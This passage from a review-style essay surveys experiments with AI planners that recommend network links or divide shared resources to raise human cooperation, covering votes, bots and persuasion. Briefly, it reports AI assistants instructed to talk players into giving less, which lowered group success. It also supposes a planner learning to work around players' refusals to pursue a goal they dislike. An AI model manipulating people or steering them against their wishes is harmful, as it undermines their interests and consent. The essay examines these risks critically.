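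Unequal starting sums make it hard to find a rule that everyone likes. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everybody puts in half. The fund receives 8 coins and grows to 12.8. If the payout is proportional to the coins each player put in, the rich player gets 8 and each of the others gets 1.6. If it is proportional to the *fraction* of their coins that they put in, everyone gets 3.2. The rich player has then given 5 coins and got 3.2 back, and may well stop giving.

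The planner learned a stricter version of the second rule, which paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. Participants played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play under again. The planner won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payouts by number of coins and 54.5% against payouts by fraction. It had no reliable lead over payouts by fraction when starting sums were most unequal. It also won 63.3% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

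These votes are better evidence of endorsement than a player's acceptance of a link, because the voters had tried both rules and their votes affected which one was used again. But the researchers chose majority rule, and three poorer players can always outvote one rich player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to carry out. Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives.

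In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an earlier version of their 2025 article, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues chose the planner's goal themselves. The planner learned to maximise the total that four players took home from a common pool, which started at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner offered units to the players, who kept some and returned the rest, and the returned units grew by 40%. If the planner handed out all 200, the players had to return about 143 to refill the pool, which left them about 57 to keep.

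Simple rules failed at this in opposite ways. Equal shares let players live off what others returned, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. The proportional rule based each offer on what the player had just returned, so anyone who returned nothing received nothing, had nothing to give back, and was permanently shut out. No group under that rule kept all four players active.

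Under the planner, 65% of groups still had at least one active player at the end, and about 36% still had all four. Players took home about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the hand-written rule that had earned them the most. The planner typically gave defectors nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

The planner's policy was hard to explain, so the team wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is (pool ÷ 200)^22. The formula gives these offers to a player who returned nothing in the previous round:

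| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Units offered to the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 200 | 100% | 50 |

Players could return only whole units, so a defector offered less than one unit could not start cooperating again. In effect, the rule excludes defectors while the pool is low and readmits them once it is nearly full.

With new participants, the rule earned players about as much as the planner and left them more equal. A retrained planner later earned more than the rule, but players still preferred the rule. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. The researchers explained how the rule worked when they introduced it, so part of the preference may be for having an explanation at all. McKee and colleagues' encouragement planner would be about as easy to explain as the rule.

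The planners are lenient at different times. The GraphNet planner was lenient early and stricter later. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner for a two-player dilemma that followed a similar order. It rewarded cooperation at first, then penalised defection as cooperation spread and the rewards became expensive. The common-pool planner was harshest when the pool was low, which is when a gift to a defector does the most damage. The best time for leniency therefore seems to depend on how expensive or damaging it is, so the GraphNet planner's timing may not suit other games.

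### Larger networks, with simulated people

In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) combined a network with shared resources. Each of the 50 players was at the centre of a small pool shared with their neighbours. The planner used the same kind of neural network as the GraphNet planner, but it divided up the pools and did not change the links.

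In networks where a few players had many links, equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional shares kept it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to nearly 1 when one person has everything. The planner brought cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

All eight training runs failed when the planner had no hand-written rules to imitate, but seven of eight succeeded when it could imitate three, including one modelled on Koster and colleagues' simple rule. The planner also did worse on some unfamiliar networks over much longer games, while a simpler rule that Oin and colleagues extracted from it continued to work well on all four types of network they tried. As with the encouragement planner, the neural network was most useful for finding a rule.

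The players in Oin and colleagues' study were all simulated, and they tended to copy neighbours who earned more. People in McKee and colleagues' experiment can't have behaved quite like that. Defectors in the planner's groups earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so players who copied high earners would have had little reason to cooperate. Oin and colleagues' results show what allocation can do when players copy higher earners, but they are a poor guide to how people would react to a program that gives them less than their neighbours.

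Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, make a similar assumption about copying. They asked how many bots a network should contain if the bots are placed at random and nobody can change links. They found that an intermediate number is best. In their main example, where everyone has four neighbours, cooperation peaks when bots fill about 40–50% of the positions. Too few bots leave cooperators without protection from defectors, while too many keep cooperators from forming clusters and block the paths by which cooperation spreads.

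The theory also gives the minimum share of bots needed for cooperators to outnumber defectors in the long run. If cooperating costs *c* per neighbour, gives each neighbour *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbours, the minimum share of bots that reward cooperation and punish defection is

(*kc*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

whenever that number is positive. At the two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost in the network cooperation game, with four neighbours, this comes to (2 − 1)/3, or one third. Bots that do nothing at all can also help, by thinning out contact between cooperators and defectors, but they would have to fill two thirds of the positions.

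Shirado and Christakis needed far fewer bots than Fu and colleagues. One bot among 16 people was enough to sustain cooperation, but that bot could change its own links and suggest changes to others. The comparison suggests that each bot can support cooperation much more by rewiring the network than by setting an example or returning favours from a fixed position. The comparison is loose because Fu and colleagues also assume that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy.

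### Advice about behaviour

An AI system can also try to raise cooperation by talking to people. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), Møller, Galdeman and colleagues recruited 1,283 people to play a game in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and pledged some of them towards preventing a fictional flood. If the pledges averaged at least 6 tokens a player, everyone kept the rest of their tokens; otherwise, they had an 80% chance of losing them all.

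In some groups, each player chatted with an AI assistant after making a first pledge and could then revise it. Some assistants argued for giving more and others for giving less, and half of them tailored their arguments to the player's answers in an earlier questionnaire.

| Condition | Rounds in which the group met the target, out of 5 | Average pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 |
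| Fixed message urging cooperation | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| Cooperative assistant | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| Cooperative assistant, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| Selfish assistant | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| Selfish assistant, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first few rounds, while the selfish assistants' effect was larger and lasted. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. Their design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Groups without an assistant already met the target three times out of four, so the success rate had much more room to fall than to rise. The selfish assistants also asked for bigger changes, typically two or three tokens fewer, while the cooperative ones typically asked for one more. Misuse is a danger whatever the size of the gap, because changing the instructions was enough to make a helpful assistant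 harmful.

Changing the links between players might have a more lasting effect than persuading them, because a player's new neighbours remain until somebody changes the links again, while a persuaded player faces the same temptation in the next round. McKee and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the planner advised the groups throughout the game. A direct test would switch the planner off halfway through and see whether cooperation lasted.

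AI can affect cooperation even among people who don't use it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked people to divide 20 tokens between themselves and a group of four. Each token given to the group paid 0.4 to every member. All the players in the main comparison had to decide without AI. Those who knew nobody was allowed to use AI gave 9.53 tokens on average, while those who knew some others might consult it gave 7.39, or 22% less. The latter also felt less close to the other members and thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate.

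The evidence for this drop is modest (p = 0.042, about 80 people in each condition), and each person made the unconditional choice only once. Some of the drop may also come from the unequal rules, because people may resent a ban that doesn't apply to others. In the network game, the planner advises openly and everyone in the group is subject to it. Its advice is about links, so players have less reason to suspect that a neighbour defected because a machine suggested it.

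Other experiments find little or no such penalty. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), contributions to a common fund differed by only a few tokens whether groups had a member labelled as AI or only members labelled as human. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated two-player dilemma with a chatbot. One chat before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, no lower than with a human partner. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation, and that much depends on how the interaction is structured and on the AI's place in the group. McKee and colleagues' success therefore gives little reason to expect that adding AI to a group will usually help.

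### What the freedom to refuse protects

Players in McKee and colleagues' experiment could refuse any recommendation from the GraphNet planner, whereas players in the common-pool game, where a planner hands out money, cannot decline an offer of zero. The ability to refuse also limits which networks the GraphNet planner can build.

But being free to refuse a link doesn't give players a say over the planner's goal. They decide only whether to link to one neighbour, and may not know what the planner is trying to achieve for the group. At Shirado and Christakis's prices, a cooperator who accepts a link to a defector loses 0.05 a round for as long as the defector keeps defecting. The planner may recommend the link because the defector is likely to start cooperating, which would benefit others. The cooperator might be happy to pay for that, but accepting the link is evidence of agreement only if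 the cooperator knows the reason for it.

A planner can also learn to work around refusals. The GraphNet planner learned in training which advice was worth giving, and a planner with a goal that the players disliked could do the same. Refusals would slow that planner down but wouldn't change the outcome it was working toward. If cooperators accepted each offer of a link to a defector 18.6% of the time, as in Zhu's data, five offers would still produce at least one link 64% of the time.

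A player who ignores all the advice can still lose neighbours who follow it, unless both sides have to agree before a link breaks. Requiring both to agree would protect people from being dropped, but it would also let a defector hold on to a cooperator who wanted to leave.

To address the worry about steering, players could be told the planner's goal before the game and then decide whether to take part. They would then be consenting to the goal itself, which they don't do by approving single links. Players could also be allowed to opt out, though opting out alone may help little if everyone else's links still follow the planner's advice. It would be more useful if the group could switch the planner off together. The group would have more control still if it could change the goal, for instance to give more weight to the earnings of cooperators.

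Researchers could use Koster and colleagues' voting method to compare the GraphNet planner with cooperative clustering. Groups would play one game with each, then vote on which to use in a third. The winner isn't obvious, because the planner's groups cooperated more, but cooperators in them earned no more than defectors on average, and some cooperators may prefer a network that favours them more clearly. Since about three-quarters of the players were cooperating by the end, their votes would probably decide the outcome. Counting the defectors' votes separately would help show whether the majority was imposing its choice.

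### From 16 strangers to an online platform

Tacchetti and colleagues say these planners are largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that researchers in the field consider them unready for real use. They see promise in using more powerful systems to shape social networks in ways that encourage cooperation, but warn that opaque algorithms could have unwanted side effects, such as the polarised opinions found on social media.

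Online platforms already recommend links. According to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026), their systems often combine data on users' activity, interests and networks, none of which records cooperation. In the network game, each player presses one of two buttons and the planner receives every choice without error, but on a platform, a helpful correction and a hostile reply may both count as activity. A planner trained on such data would optimize whatever the data measured, and could succeed at that while cooperation got worse.

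The choice of goal also matters more on a platform, because its owner may earn money from something other than cooperation. Cooperation fell in the groups whose planner recommended as many links as possible, and a platform that rewards its recommendation system for each new connection has a similar goal.

People would also have time to learn how to exploit the system. The GraphNet planner has no memory and nearly always recommends links between players who have just cooperated. A defector with four cooperating neighbours could cooperate for one round, at a cost of 0.20, to gain new links. If this brings two new cooperating neighbours, the player earns an extra 0.20 a round after going back to defecting. That recovers the cost after one round and makes a profit if the new links last longer. A planner with a memory could detect someone who did this repeatedly, but on many platforms that person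 could open a new account.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a program that learned to set taxes for simulated workers. The workers learned to lower their tax by moving income from one year to another. People who know that a planner will learn from their behaviour might also act strategically during training to influence its final policy.

There is some evidence that players' experience with a planner doesn't always undermine it. Koster and colleagues had groups play their common-pool game three times in a row with the retrained planner. The players' total take-home rose from the first game to the third, whereas with the proportional rule it fell. These players got to know how the planner behaved and still did better with it, though three short games gave them far less time to look for weaknesses than a platform's users would have.
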